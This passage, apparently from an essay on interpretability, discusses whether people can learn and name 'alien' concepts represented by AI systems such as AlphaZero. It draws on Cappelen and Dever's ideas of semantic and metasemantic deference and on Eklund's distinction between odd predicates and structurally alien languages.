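The study doesn't quite show that the players learned what the features refer to. The researchers counted an answer as good if it agreed with AlphaZero's choice, so the players learned to agree with the network. With four players and no comparison group, we can't rule out that they picked up its general style or got used to an unusual kind of puzzle. A more direct test would be to have them sort new positions by whether the concept applies, and compare their sorting with the activity along **v**. In chess, strong players or other programs can also check the network itself by playing a position out and seeing who wins.

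### Words for alien concepts

Cappelen and Dever, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, discuss what to do when a system represents something we have no word for. In their example, lifespans in a community are falling. An AI system searches medical records, weather data and much else, and identifies a crucial factor. It points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor might be an unknown disease, in which case we would only need to name it. But it might fit our categories so poorly that we couldn't tell what sort of thing to look for.

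They describe two ways to proceed. *Bridging* means finding a concept of ours that is similar to the system's or partly overlaps with it. *Integration* means adopting the system's concept as our own. The easy way to integrate a concept is to invent a word, say "gloobish", and define it as "has the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes". They call this semantic deference, because the system is part of what the word means. Such a definition barely helps us understand the concept. Similarly, someone who can't read Greek could define "iliadic" to mean whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean, and would be no closer to understanding them.

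If an interpreter labels a latent "whatever activates latent 204", the label can't be wrong, but it gives no information about what the latent refers to. We want a new word like "gloobish" to mean the property itself, with the system serving only to connect us to it, much as most people can talk about elm trees because botanists can identify them. Cappelen and Dever call this metasemantic deference. They doubt that we can defer to an AI system so easily, since we defer to botanists partly because we think botanists know about trees, and an AI system may not know anything in that sense.

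They also warn against defending a label by inventing a theory of content to suit it. Suppose Alex claims that a pet rock is saying that it is snowing, because meaning in rocks depends on where the quartz crystals are. Alex would have to give some reason to think that crystals could give rise to meaning at all. Similarly, an interpreter can't make a label for an alien feature correct just by declaring that features of that kind refer in their own way.

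Some unfamiliar concepts are less accessible to us than others. In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund distinguishes predicates that group things oddly from languages with a different structure. The standard example of an odd predicate is Nelson Goodman's "grue", which applies to things that are green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed by then. A grue-like predicate may be too complicated to learn in practice, but it still applies to some things and not to others, so a label would at least be the right kind of expression for it. A structurally alien language might have no names or predicates, or even no sentences that are true or false. If a network's features belonged to something like that, a short English description would be the wrong kind of expression for them, and choosing a different description wouldn't help.

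AlphaZero's concepts look like the milder kind, since each applies to some positions more than to others. We can only speculate about how common the severe kind will be. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that advanced systems' concepts for familiar objects are likely to stay close to ours, because there may be no better way to recognise dogs than by the features people already use. It also predicts that concepts in physics and mathematics will become much stranger, as ours have since ancient Greece. If so, labels will become harder to write in the fields where systems overtake us. Mathematics may be a partial exception, because people can check a proof line by line even when they would never have thought of its central concept.

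### When learning a concept gives access

Whether learning to use a concept counts as access to its referent depends on what the learner can do afterwards. People could recognise water and talk about it long before anyone knew its chemical composition, so access doesn't require a definition or a theory. A grandmaster who has learned a concept from a chess network, and can identify new positions where it applies without the network's help, seems to understand it as well as most of us understand "elegant" or "sarcastic".

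But the grandmaster also has to be able to find out that the network is wrong. People could be trained on thousands of examples until their predictions of a latent's activity were nearly always right. If matching the latent was the only standard in their training, they would learn its errors too. Their judgements would then be no more independent of the network than a second copy of it, and they couldn't tell whether "horse" or "horse or cow at night" was the right label. The concept has to affect success at something other than matching the latent, such as winning a game.

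The same applies to the falling lifespans. Doctors might learn from the system to recognise gloobish patients so well that they no longer needed it. They could then remove whatever these patients have in common from some households and leave it in others. If people in the first group lived longer, the doctors would have evidence that "gloobish" picks out something that shortens lives and that neither they nor the system had produced. If lifespans didn't change, the doctors would have reason to suspect that they had only learned to repeat the system's mistake.
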